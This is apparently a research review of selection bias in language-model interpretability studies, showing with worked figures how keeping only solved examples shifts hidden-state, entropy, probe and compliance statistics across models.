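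Across sixteen models and four benchmarks, the more accurate combinations of model and benchmark committed about half a standard deviation earlier than the average for that benchmark. But about 64 percent of the variance in commitment time was between traces of the same model on the same benchmark. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues separated correct from incorrect traces and sorted them by how the leading answer changed. In a "rescue", for example, the right answer trails at first but finishes in the lead. This sorting does not compare average commitment times, so it does not measure a selection gap either. Commitment time is also undefined when no answer settles, so a model that settles less often has fewer measurable traces even before they are filtered for correctness.

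### The shape of the path through hidden states

A model that reasons in writing produces a new hidden state with every token, and the sequence of states at one layer forms a path. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) measured the path's effective dimension, the smallest number of directions needed to account for a fixed share of its variance. A path that stays on a straight line has an effective dimension of 1.

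The researchers chose 43 problems from the easiest level and 43 from the hardest level of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 answered each problem three times, and the researchers took hidden states from a layer three quarters of the way through each network. The effective dimensions in the table use 95 percent of the variance.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
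|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on easy problems | 63.6% | 85.3% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy on hard problems | 11.6% | 17.1% | 48.1% |
| Effective dimension, easy problems | 133.3 | 126.6 | 155.5 |
| Effective dimension, hard problems | 185.7 | 205.8 | 284.5 |
| AUROC for telling hard from easy | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hard problem scores higher than a randomly chosen easy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The separation between hard and easy problems is strong at every model size, including 7B, where the model solves almost half of the hard problems.

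Masoomi and colleagues show the precondition for a gap in effective dimension between right and wrong answers, but they don't measure the gap. Their figures are enough to calculate its between-strata part, which comes from a change in the mix of easy and hard problems. The last row below assumes that right and wrong answers to equally hard problems have the same average effective dimension, which may be false.

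| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems' share of right answers | 15% | 17% | 33% |
| Average over all answers | 159.5 | 166.2 | 220.0 |
| Between-strata part of the gap | −18.1 | −26.4 | −21.5 |
| Implied average over right answers | 141.4 | 139.8 | 198.5 |

The 1.5B model's effective dimension is about 7 higher than the 0.5B model's over all answers, but the implied difference over right answers is slightly negative. The difference between the 0.5B and 7B models hardly changes, from 60.5 over all answers to 57.1 over right ones, because the gap between all answers and right answers is nearly the same size in both models. This gap is smallest in the 0.5B model, even though its right answers lean most towards easy problems, because its effective dimension rises least from easy to hard problems. Leaving out the three middle levels of difficulty probably makes all of these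 gaps larger than they would be on the full benchmark.

The same study also tried to predict correctness from seven other features of the path, such as its average position and speed. At 0.5B, 1.5B and 7B, the AUROC was 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 using the first fifth of each answer, and 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90 using the whole answer. These results may partly reflect problem difficulty rather than differences in hidden states between success and failure. Going by the accuracies in the first table, knowing only whether each problem was easy or hard could give an AUROC of about 0.78, 0.84 and 0.80. Difficulty alone could therefore account for nearly all of the result at 1.5B. At 0.5B and 7B, the features seem to carry some further information, but this could be finer differences in difficulty within each level.

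### Longer answers change the statistic by themselves

Answer length limits effective dimension, because a path through n points can't have more than n − 1 dimensions. Harder problems usually get longer answers, so some increase would be likely even if the model moved through its hidden states in the same way. Masoomi and colleagues found nearly the same separation of easy from hard in the first 20 percent of each answer, but length could still contribute, because a fifth of a long answer is longer than a fifth of a short one. The difference between easy and hard also remained when they dropped answers that hit the 1,200-token limit (52.6, 75.7 and 118.6), which rules out the limit as the cause but doesn't rule out length in general.

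Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, tested how much length matters. They compared six reasoning-trained models with matched instruction-tuned models that had no reasoning training. They used 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether any assignment of true and false meets a list of logical conditions. They estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models.

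Their main statistic was directness, the straight-line distance between the start and end of the path divided by the distance travelled along it. In a random walk of N steps, the straight-line distance grows roughly with √N and the distance travelled grows with N. Directness therefore falls roughly as 1/√N, even when the steps follow the same random process. To correct for this, the researchers regressed directness on the logarithm of answer length for each model and layer, then correlated the residuals with difficulty.

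On programming problems, correcting for path length changed the median correlation between difficulty and directness in the reasoning-trained models from −0.73 to +0.41. Harder problems had seemed to produce more wandering paths, but after the correction their paths were straighter than their length would predict. For the instruction-tuned models, the corrected median was near zero, at −0.04.

Gjølbye and colleagues also measured effective dimension at 90 percent of the variance (PCA90). In the reasoning-trained models, accounting for length reduced its correlation with difficulty from +0.65 to +0.18 on programming and from +0.58 to 0.00 on satisfiability. In the instruction-tuned models, the correlation went from +0.24 to −0.03 on programming and from +0.07 to −0.26 on satisfiability, and results on mathematics were mixed. So a good part of the difference that Masoomi and colleagues found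 is probably due to length. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Gjølbye and colleagues sampled only every tenth token and measured difficulty differently.

Another estimate of dimension, TwoNN, compares each state's distances to its two nearest neighbours on the path. On programming problems, it was nearly unrelated to difficulty in the instruction-tuned models even before correction (−0.01). In the reasoning-trained models, the value went from −0.41 before correction to +0.03 after. These two results and corrected PCA90 in the reasoning-trained models on satisfiability are the clearest cases here of a hidden-state statistic that doesn't vary with difficulty.

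The results also depend on the choice of correction. Replacing the logarithm with 1/√N gave almost the same results for directness, with a rank agreement of 0.96. Agreement was about zero for a regression with both variables on a logarithmic scale, and −0.62 when only answers of similar length were compared. Gjølbye and colleagues report that the difference between reasoning-trained and instruction-tuned models on programming held under all four corrections, though its size varied. The figure of +0.41 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears for how difficulty affects directness at a fixed length.

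There is better evidence that activations carry information about difficulty beyond length. The researchers removed what length could explain from both the hidden states and the difficulty scores, then trained linear probes to predict difficulty. On programming problems, the best probes for the reasoning-trained models explained 22 to 37 percent of the variation in difficulty on held-out problems, compared with about 4 percent for simple features of the prompt such as word count. In one model, the researchers then erased the directions from which a linear probe could read difficulty. The correlation between difficulty and corrected directness stayed at 0.48, so difficulty seems to affect these hidden states in at least two fairly separate ways.

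If failed answers are longer and length changes the statistic, leaving those answers out produces a real gap in the uncorrected number, because the covariance identity doesn't depend on why a statistic varies. Correcting for length yields a different statistic with its own gap, which may be smaller or have the opposite sign. The correction may also remove something of interest, if working for longer is part of how a model handles a hard problem.

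Corrected values also cause a problem when comparing models. Residuals from an ordinary regression average zero over the examples in the fit. Gjølbye and colleagues fit a separate regression for each model, so corrected directness averages zero over all examples for every model and can't be used to tell whether one model's paths are straighter than another's. If a researcher averaged these residuals over solved problems only, the result would consist entirely of the selection gap.

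### Knowing a fact and reading its truth value

On factual questions, difficulty depends largely on whether the model knows the fact. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, asked whether knowing the fact changes how a model represents truth. The method takes pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", subtracts the hidden state at the end of one from the hidden state at the end of the other, and finds the direction along which these differences are largest. If position along that direction separates new true and false sentences as well as a linear probe on the whole hidden state does, one dimension is enough. Worse separation suggests that the information is spread over more dimensions.

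In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the single direction reached an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 pairs of common facts that the model knew, and the full probe reached 0.989, a gap of 0.051. On 250 pairs from CounterFact, which contains many obscure facts, the single direction reached 0.792 and the full probe 0.854, a gap of 0.062. The model correctly completed only 32 percent of a sample of CounterFact prompts. The truth value was clearly harder to read for the less familiar facts, but the gap grew by only 0.011. Mixing in questions from a different dataset raised the gap to 0.203, so the number of dimensions depended far more on the variety of the material than on whether the model knew the facts.

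Vicidomini then compared fourteen small models and concluded that, within each family, the shortfall shrinks as the model knows more facts. The reported figures fit this for the two Llama 3.2 models, but not for the other families with more than one model. The Granite model that knew 34 percent of the facts had a slightly larger shortfall (0.150) than the one that knew 26 percent (0.144). Among the Gemma models, the one that knew slightly less had a much smaller shortfall (0.007 against 0.098). The Qwen model that knew the fewest facts had a smaller shortfall than the next larger model.

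The AUROC of the single direction follows knowledge more closely. It rises with the share of known facts across all five Qwen models, from 0.705 at 28 percent to 0.844 at 40 percent, and also in the Llama 3.2 and Granite pairs, but not in Gemma. These models also differ in size and training, so knowledge may not be the cause. The study compares whole sets of facts and whole models, and doesn't separate known from unknown facts within CounterFact. It supports the precondition for readability and, more weakly, for dimensionality. It bears on the knowledge filter rather than the correctness filter.

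### Right and wrong answers compared

Gjølbye and colleagues repeated their analysis of corrected directness separately on correct and incorrect traces. The table shows the median correlation with difficulty.

| Problems | Models | All traces | Correct only | Incorrect only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | reasoning-trained | +0.41 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Programming | instruction-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
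| Mathematics | reasoning-trained | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Mathematics | instruction-tuned | −0.11 | +0.05 | −0.03 |
| Satisfiability | reasoning-trained | +0.26 | +0.51 | +0.31 |
| Satisfiability | instruction-tuned | +0.24 | +0.23 | +0.16 |

On programming problems, the main finding holds when only correct traces are kept. This is only partly reassuring, because the correct-only analysis kept between 257 and 362 problems for each reasoning-trained model but only 52 to 183 for each instruction-tuned one. On satisfiability problems, the difference between the two groups' medians is 0.02 over all traces and 0.28 over correct ones, so a researcher who kept only correct traces would have reported a clear effect of reasoning training that is almost absent from the full set.

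The lost problems are probably not the main cause of that change, since each reasoning-trained model had at least one correct trace on 458 or more of the 500 satisfiability problems. The filter mostly removed wrong attempts at problems that the model got right on another attempt. Many of the remaining successes could be guesses, since there are only two possible answers. These are differences between medians over a handful of models, so their exact sizes are not very reliable. They are correlations with difficulty, not averages of directness, so they don't give a selection gap as defined earlier. But they are the closest to one among these hidden-state results, and they suggest that a correctness filter can change a comparison between models.

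Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, compared token entropy in right and wrong answers at the same level of difficulty, using models that reason over both images and text. At each token they computed the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged it over a short run of tokens, and counted how often the average was high. A high average marks a stretch where the model could have continued in several ways. The measure describes the model's output probabilities, not its middle layers.

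Correct answers had markedly fewer high-entropy tokens than incorrect ones on easy problems, but typically had more on hard problems. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that exploration is a distraction on easy problems but necessary on hard ones, where the model has to try several approaches. Because the selection gap has the same sign as the difference between solved and failed examples, the result implies a negative gap among easy problems and a positive one among hard problems. The evidence therefore goes beyond the precondition by indicating the gap's direction, though not its size.

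The sign of the gap for a whole benchmark, meaning the solved-only average minus the all-example average, then depends on the model. In an invented example, a benchmark has equal numbers of easy and hard problems. Correct answers average 10 high-entropy tokens on easy problems and 60 on hard ones, while wrong answers average 20 and 40. A strong model that solves 90 percent of both kinds has a solved-only average of 35 and an all-example average of 34.5, so its gap is +0.5. A weak model that solves 70 percent of the easy problems and 10 percent of the hard ones has averages of 16.25 and 27.5, so its gap is −11.25. The weak model's gap is +18 on hard problems alone, but its overall gap is negative because most of the problems it solves are easy, and correct answers to those contain fewer high-entropy tokens.

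Length may also explain part of this pattern. In the same data, correct answers were shorter than wrong ones on easy problems and longer on hard ones, and longer answers can contain more high-entropy tokens. The difference between correct and wrong answers in the share of high-entropy tokens might not change sign in the same way.

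## How large a gap has been measured between solved and all examples?

The most direct measurement comes from an experiment that Pan and Pan ran in August 2026, in which leaving out failures raised the scores of four language models by 1.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The score measures how often a model gives the right answer after the researchers edit one step of an arithmetic task. Because the score doesn't involve hidden states, the experiment shows that a selection gap can occur in practice but not how large it is for any internal-state statistic. No study of activations seems to have set out to measure the gap, although one study of how models count list items published enough figures to calculate it.

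### How a failed task can still be scored

Each task is a small network of integer calculations in which later steps use earlier results. In an invented example, S1 = 7 + 5, S2 = S1 × 3 and S3 = S2 − 4, so the answer is 32. The researchers edit the task by overriding an intermediate value. If they replace the second line with "S2 = 10 (given)", the answer should become 6. A program called the symbolic executor computes the new answer by replaying the steps after the edit. The model "complies" if its answer to the edited task matches the program's.

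A model that answered 30 instead of 32 on the original task can therefore still comply by answering 6 after the edit. Edited questions in ordinary language often have no single answer that a program could check.

The model receives the edited task as a separate problem, without its earlier reasoning. Compliance is therefore close to a second accuracy score on a slightly different problem, and is a fairly indirect test of whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. The experiment still demonstrates selection, because the covariance identity holds for any two recorded outcomes.

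### The gap in six models

The table gives the results for four models that failed some tasks and two that solved every task.

| Model | Tasks | Accuracy | Compliance, all tasks | Compliance, solved tasks | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | +1.6 | −3.4 to +6.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 | −2.6 to +7.2 |
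| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 | +4.3 to +10.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | +6.0 | +0.2 to +11.8 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 20 | 100% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 17 | 100% | 52.9% | 52.9% | 0 | – |

GLM-5.3 solved 515 of 1,000 tasks and complied on 299 of those, or 58.1 percent. It also complied on 208 of the 485 tasks it failed, so its compliance rate across all tasks was 50.7 percent (507 of 1,000), which is 7.4 points lower than on solved tasks alone.

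Only the gaps for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash are individually significant, and DeepSeek-v4-flash's only barely. The other two runs were too small to detect gaps of the size observed. Pan and Pan's projections suggest that detecting a 1.6-point gap would take more than 5,000 tasks. Their main test pools the four models and compares solved with failed tasks within each. The odds of compliance were 1.70 times as high on solved tasks as on failed ones (p < 0.000001). Without GLM-5.3, which supplies most of the data, the association is weaker but still significant (p = 0.025).

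The two less accurate models have the larger gaps, partly because they have more failures to leave out. Compliance was 15.2 points higher on solved than on failed tasks for GLM-5.3, and 7.5 points higher for GLM-5.2. Even with a 15.2-point difference, GLM-5.2 would have had a gap of only 3.2 points, because it failed 21 percent of its tasks. The odds ratios range from 1.33 to 1.84 and are statistically compatible with a single value, so the data don't show that success and compliance are more closely related in weaker models.

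Pan and Pan gave the last two models tasks easy enough that every valid answer was right, so the zeros for these models are true by definition. Even so, the models answered only 53 and 60 percent of the edited versions correctly. Something other than arithmetic ability must be holding compliance down, perhaps the way models read a "given" value where they expect a calculation. Compliance isn't low on every kind of task, since GLM-5.3 scored 99.5 percent on both the original and edited versions of 200 logic circuits.

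### Tasks with one operation drive the difficulty effect

Pan and Pan sorted the GLM-5.3 tasks by the number of operations that could be edited.

| Editable operations | Tasks | Accuracy | Compliance, all tasks | Compliance, solved tasks | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 92.2% | 94.2% | +2.0 |
| 2 | 104 | 66% | 75.0% | 73.9% | −1.1 |
| 3 | 232 | 56% | 37.9% | 40.8% | +2.8 |
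| 5 | 223 | 51% | 42.6% | 49.6% | +7.0 |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 32.0% | 40.5% | +8.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 36% | 41.5% | 50.0% | +8.5 |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 55.3% | 61.3% | +6.0 |

Differences between these strata account for 3.1 points of the total gap, and differences within them account for 4.2. The between-strata share is 43 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 27 to 69 percent. When Pan and Pan instead sorted the same tasks by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share was 27 percent. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, sorting by operations gives a share of 22 percent, but the interval runs from −39 to 112 percent, so that run provides almost no information about the split.

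Operation count is a poor scale of difficulty for this purpose. Accuracy falls steadily as operations are added, but compliance drops sharply up to three operations and is higher again at eleven. Pan and Pan suggest that the eleven-operation tasks may be easier than they look because they form long chains rather than branching networks, or that the rise may be due to chance. For GLM-5.3, the edited version was harder than the original at three operations (38 against 56 percent) but easier at eleven (55 against 30 percent).

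In the published counts, compliance among tasks with two or more operations is 45.3 percent overall and 50.8 percent on solved tasks, a gap of 5.5 points. Only 0.9 of those points come from differences between operation-count strata. So the mix of difficulties, as measured by operation count, matters mainly because the solved set contains a disproportionate share of single-operation tasks, where compliance is over 90 percent.

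Difficulty may still matter elsewhere. The original and edited tasks share nearly all their numbers and steps, so an awkward multiplication or a confusing layout can make both hard without changing the operation count. Pan and Pan do not explain the within-strata part, which is reasonable given their measures.

### Reweighting and missing answers

Reweighting is meant to restore the original mix of tasks by giving more weight to solved tasks of kinds the model seldom solves. Pan and Pan weighted each solved task by one divided by the estimated chance of solving a task with that many operations. Estimating these chances with a smooth curve lowered GLM-5.3's solved-only compliance from 58.1 to 56.4 percent, and using the model's accuracy in each operation-count stratum lowered it to 55.5 percent. Compliance over all tasks was 50.7 percent, so the two versions removed 23 and 34 percent of the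 gap.

The second figure is smaller than the 43 percent between-strata share because reweighting also increases the within-strata part. It gives more weight to tasks with many operations, where that part is larger. The within-strata part averages 4.2 points over the solved set's mix of tasks and 4.8 points over the full set's mix, so 4.8 points remain after reweighting.

Missing and unreadable answers had less effect. Of the 1,600 tasks for the four models, 87 had such answers, which Pan and Pan counted as non-compliant. This lowers compliance more on failed tasks, where more of these answers occur. Dropping the 87 tasks instead reduces the gap from 7.4 to 7.1 points for GLM-5.3, from 6.0 to 5.2 for DeepSeek-v4-flash, from 2.4 to 2.3 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and from 1.6 to 0.9 for GLM-5.2.

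That rule can matter much more when the effect is small. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) examines what models can report about their own computation, using d′, a measure of detection that is zero when reports carry no information. Dropping unreadable reports gave a pooled difference in d′ of 0.022, and counting them as zero evidence gave −0.061. The paper treats neither as evidence of an effect in either direction. Keeping unreadable reports can also mislead. In one case with only 10 complete pairs, it produced an apparent effect of 0.83, almost entirely because unreadable reports were more common in one condition than in the other.

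### A change in ranking too small to trust

On all tasks, DeepSeek-v4-pro has the highest compliance of the four models that failed some tasks. On solved tasks alone, it has lower compliance than both DeepSeek-v4-flash and GLM-5.3, although it is much more accurate than either.

The differences are far too small to establish a reversal. DeepSeek-v4-flash leads DeepSeek-v4-pro by 0.7 points on solved tasks, with a standard error of about 6 points if the two samples are treated as independent. DeepSeek-v4-pro leads by 2.8 points over all tasks, with a standard error of about 4.5. We can't tell which model has the higher compliance under either rule.

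### Shortcuts and other limits

The experiment offers little evidence on shortcuts. The tasks included a suggested answer that a model could copy instead of calculating, and the suggestion was correct 72 percent of the time. Pan and Pan found no copying in their main runs, but their detector only flagged answers that matched the suggestion and were either wrong or came with reasoning that mentioned it. It would have missed a model that silently copied a correct suggestion. Compliance in DeepSeek-v4-flash was nearly the same with correct and incorrect suggestions (53.8 and 55.4 percent), which is also compatible with some copying in both groups.

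Smaller follow-up tests did produce copying. When the prompt explicitly told DeepSeek-v4-pro to rely on a "definitive" value that was wrong, the model gave that value on all 12 tasks where the researchers could tell. A correctness filter would remove all 12 cases, including a representative one in which the model worked out the right answer in its reasoning and then replaced it with the suggested value. These tests used separate deployments and show that such cases can occur, but not that they contributed to the main gaps.

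All the evidence of a nonzero gap comes from arithmetic. The logic circuits were so easy that they produced too few failures, and an attempt with paths through graphs yielded only 3 readable answers to 20 edited tasks. Pan and Pan also note that compliance on a failed task is ambiguous, since a model may handle the edit properly or reach the new answer by accident. Their all-example value avoids selection but doesn't resolve this ambiguity.

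Pan and Pan published totals and counts by stratum but not the individual records. Other researchers can therefore reproduce the main gaps and the split by operation count, as above, but can't try a better measure of difficulty or compare the models on the common set (the tasks that all of them solved).

### A gap calculated from hidden states

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) come closest to a comparable measurement on activations in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*. They asked seven open models to count the items in 520 bracketed lists, each containing 3 to 15 common English words. For each model, they trained a linear probe to predict the number of items from the last layer's hidden state just before the model answered. A prediction counted as right if it rounded to the true number.

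The paper reports each model's accuracy, the probe's accuracy and the number of lists on which the probe was right but the model was wrong. The selection gap can be calculated from these three figures. For Qwen 2.5 32B, for example, the probe was right on 480 lists, and the model failed 131 of them. The probe was therefore right on 349 of the 366 lists that the model solved, or 95.4 percent, compared with 92.3 percent of all lists. The paper doesn't report these gaps, so the ones in the table were calculated from its figures, without intermediate rounding.

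| Model | Model accuracy | Probe right, all lists | Probe right, solved lists | Probe right, failed lists | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B | 30.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 95.3% | +1.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.2% | 91.9% | 94.6% | 90.2% | +2.7 |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 40.2% | 93.5% | 93.8% | 93.2% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.5% | 97.9% | 99.6% | 96.4% | +1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 57.5% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 89.1% | +2.6 |
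| Qwen 2.5 32B | 70.4% | 92.3% | 95.4% | 85.1% | +3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 88.7% | 95.8% | 97.0% | 86.4% | +1.2 |

All seven gaps are positive. A rough significance test finds a difference between solved and failed lists in four of the models (Llama and the three Qwen 2.5 models). But the gaps don't grow as the models get weaker. OLMo, which solved only 30 percent of the lists, has a smaller gap than Qwen 2.5 32B, which solved 70 percent. Keeping only solved lists excludes many more lists for OLMo, but its probe does almost as well on the failed lists as on the solved ones.

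The gaps are small partly because the probes were right on 92 to 98 percent of all lists, so removing failures could raise their accuracy by at most 8 points. Llama's gap was 1.7 points out of a possible 2.1. These results don't rule out a much larger gap for a statistic with more room to vary.

R1-Distill Qwen 32B ranks fourth of seven over all lists and last over solved ones, but as with Pan and Pan's models, the differences are too small to show that the order really changes. The loss of the failed lists is more striking. On 346 of the 363 lists that OLMo failed, the right number was still readable from its hidden state. A study restricted to solved lists couldn't have reached Ait Hou and colleagues' conclusion that the models usually go wrong late, while producing the answer, rather than by failing to form a count.

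### Other hidden-state results, with a direction but no full gap

Some evidence suggests a small negative gap for the layer at which a model commits to its answer. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) correlated this layer with whether the answer was wrong, for five open models on several datasets. The correlation was positive in 97 percent of cases but below 0.3 in 80 percent, so models tended to commit to wrong answers slightly later. Under the correlation form of the gap, a correlation of 0.3 would make the solved-only average 0.3 standard deviations too early for a model that solves half the examples, and 0.6 too early for one that solves a fifth.

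The gap can also differ a lot between two quantities read from the same states. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 to add two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with meaningless dots between the question and the answer. When the model was right, the logit lens could read both numbers and then their sum, but when it was wrong, only the two numbers were readable. The model solved roughly a quarter of these questions, so if the sum is never readable on failures, its readability across all examples is only about a quarter of its readability on solved ones, while the gap for the two separate numbers could be close to zero.

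*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found differences in both directions between solved and failed questions. Biran and colleagues tried to decode the intermediate answer to two-step questions from the model's hidden state. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the intermediate answer is John Lennon. In LLaMA 2 7B they succeeded on 56 percent of solved questions and 41 percent of failed ones, but in Pythia 6.9B the figures were 75 and 78 percent. These figures can't be combined into a rate for all examples, because the two groups were sampled separately and a failed question was kept only if the model knew both facts, which excludes failures due to a missing fact.

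## Which interpretability studies keep only successes, and how do their samples differ between models?

Most of the studies below don't keep only correct answers. Several keep questions whose underlying facts the model knows, one mostly keeps failures, and one uses every prompt. All but the last of these rules give each model its own sample, and the samples can differ a lot. In one study of factual questions, about 5,760 questions were usable for GPT-4o, but only about 1,760 of those were also usable for the smaller GPT-4o mini. None of the studies appears to report an internal-state statistic for two models on both their own samples and a shared one, so we can't tell from them whether the difference in samples distorted a comparison.

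### Questions about a single fact

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is an early example of filtering. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) obscured the subject of a sentence with noise, then restored hidden states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. They used only facts that the model already knew. For a single fact, filtering for knowledge is nearly the same as filtering for correct answers, because researchers usually test whether a model knows a fact, such as where the Eiffel Tower is, by checking whether it answers correctly.

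In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) mostly keep failures rather than successes. They wanted to know why a model gives a wrong answer when the right one can be decoded from its hidden states. They gave eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same 500 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, books and other entities. They counted a question as a failure if the first token of the right answer wasn't the model's top choice among tokens containing a letter or digit.

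They then checked whether the right answer was readable in the middle layers. It counted as readable if its first token scored higher there than the first tokens of up to eight wrong answers of the same kind, such as other birthplaces for a question about a birthplace. They computed these scores with the logit lens, with a version of the lens that has a fitted correction for each layer, and with a trained probe. The table uses the corrected lens. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, divides the readable failures by all 500 questions.

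| Model | Failures kept | Readable, share of failures | Readable failures, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 358 | 42.5% | 30.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 369 | 41.7% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 383 | 41.5% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 399 | 39.3% | 31.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 403 | 40.2% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 409 | 33.3% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 423 | 38.5% | 32.6% |
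| Qwen2.5 3B, instruction-tuned | 426 | 37.8% | 32.2% |

Llama 3.1 8B ranks first by the share of its failures in which the right answer was readable, but seventh by those failures as a share of all questions. Llama 3.2 1B moves from sixth to first. The second measure also depends on how often the model was wrong, and the 1B model was wrong more often.

We shouldn't take either order very seriously, because seven of the eight values in the last column lie within about two points of each other and each has a standard error of about two points. The order also depends on the method. With the plain logit lens, Llama 3.1 8B stays ahead of the 1B model both among failures (36.0 against 27.2 percent) and over all questions (25.8 against 23.0 percent).

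#### Successes as a yardstick

Ruscio and Thompson also use successes, but as a reference for altering failures. They measured how strongly the final hidden state points towards the right answer's first token, which they call "answer support". In each failed example, they then set answer support to the median among the same model's successes. This made the right token the top choice in 83 to 92 percent of failures across the eight models. Moving the state equally far in a random direction did so in at most 0.6 percent.

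The models answered between 13.8 and 28.0 percent of the 500 questions correctly, so each median target comes from at most 69 to 140 successes. In principle, this could affect comparisons between models. Among five further models from the Qwen3 family, the share of failures repaired in this way rose from 47.0 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 85.4 percent at 14 billion, with a slight dip between 4 and 8 billion. If the smallest model succeeds only on easy questions, a target taken from harder ones might repair a different share of its failures. Ruscio and Thompson acknowledge that the result depends on the calibration target, but their figures don't show that the choice of successes produced the trend.

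#### Pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question

The most selective test in the study uses only questions that the model answers correctly under one prompt format and incorrectly under another. The two formats differ only in layout and instruction line. The study found 45 such prompt pairs for Llama 3.1 8B, 34 for Mistral 7B, and between 18 and 31 for each of the other six models.

The researchers copied the hidden state that enters the last quarter of the network from the successful prompt into the failing one. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the right token the top choice in 88.9 percent of pairs, compared with 2.2 percent when the copied state came from a different question. In the base version of Qwen2.5 3B, with only 18 pairs, the figures were 55.6 and 5.6 percent, and the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 22 to 78 percentage points.

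Pairing each success with a failure on the same question avoids one problem with solved-only samples, because the two can't differ in which fact they require. But the sample contains only borderline questions, where a change of layout flips the model's answer, and these questions probably differ between models. The higher figure for Llama therefore doesn't establish that its late layers make better use of a copied state than Qwen's do, and Ruscio and Thompson don't claim this. The five Qwen3 models had 60 pairs each, but not necessarily on the same questions.

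### Questions that combine two facts

A two-hop question requires the model to recall one fact and use it to look up another. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model needs to know that Stevie Wonder sang the song and who his mother is. Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt doesn't name, is the bridging entity. As in the earlier spider example, the knowledge filter and the correctness filter can keep quite different questions.

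#### Measuring every prompt

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, measured recall of the bridging entity without filtering prompts by the model's answer. They applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log-probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. They then replaced the song with one by another singer, such as "Thriller", and calculated the share of prompts for which the log-probability was higher with the original song, where chance is 50 percent.

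The test covered 45,595 prompts and three sizes of Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the smallest model, the share peaked at 71 percent in layer 31. Changing the relation instead of the song, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'", gave a peak of 63 percent in layer 20. Recall became more frequent as the models got larger, but the use of the recalled entity to find the final answer did not.

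This comparison has no selection gap because it includes every prompt. However, a model that never learned who sang "Superstition" cannot recall the answer, so the improvement with size could partly reflect larger models having learned more facts. A researcher could separate learning from recall by testing each model only on facts it has learned, but then the three models would no longer share a sample.

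#### Keeping the facts that each model knows

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested 19 models on questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset of 71,569 two-hop questions. For each combination of model and question type, they drew 1,500 questions at random and reported accuracy only on those where the model correctly answered both of the single-fact questions that make up the two-hop question.

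They also adopted Biran and colleagues' check for shortcuts, asking each question again without the starting entity or the first relation and excluding cases where the model still answered correctly. If a model can name the spouse of "the performer" without being told the song, its correct answer to the full question doesn't show that it identified the performer.

The statistic here is accuracy with and without written reasoning, which doesn't involve hidden states. Accuracy was lower without written reasoning, and the gap may be shrinking as models get larger. Balesni and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,500 questions they kept for each model or describe a set shared by all models. Even the direction of any bias is hard to guess. A weaker model may know mainly famous facts, which could make its two-hop questions easier, perhaps because the answer to the whole question appears in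 its training data. But the paper doesn't compare the kept questions, so there is no evidence that this happened.

Their main experiments mostly avoid the filter by training four models on facts about invented people and relationships, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models learned the single facts almost perfectly, so there was little to filter out. All four performed at chance on new two-hop questions when they had to answer without written reasoning. This compares the models fairly on the same facts, but facts learned in a short round of extra training may not behave like facts learned from the original training data.

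Another experiment gives a rough idea of how much a knowledge filter can change a score. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented first facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and relied on it to already know the second, such as who created that language. It answered more than 99 percent of the first questions correctly, about 65 percent of the second and about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. If it could solve a two-hop question only when it knew the second fact, keeping only questions with known facts would raise its two-hop accuracy to about 31 percent (20/65), a gain of about 11 points. The gain would be smaller for a model that knew more of the second facts.

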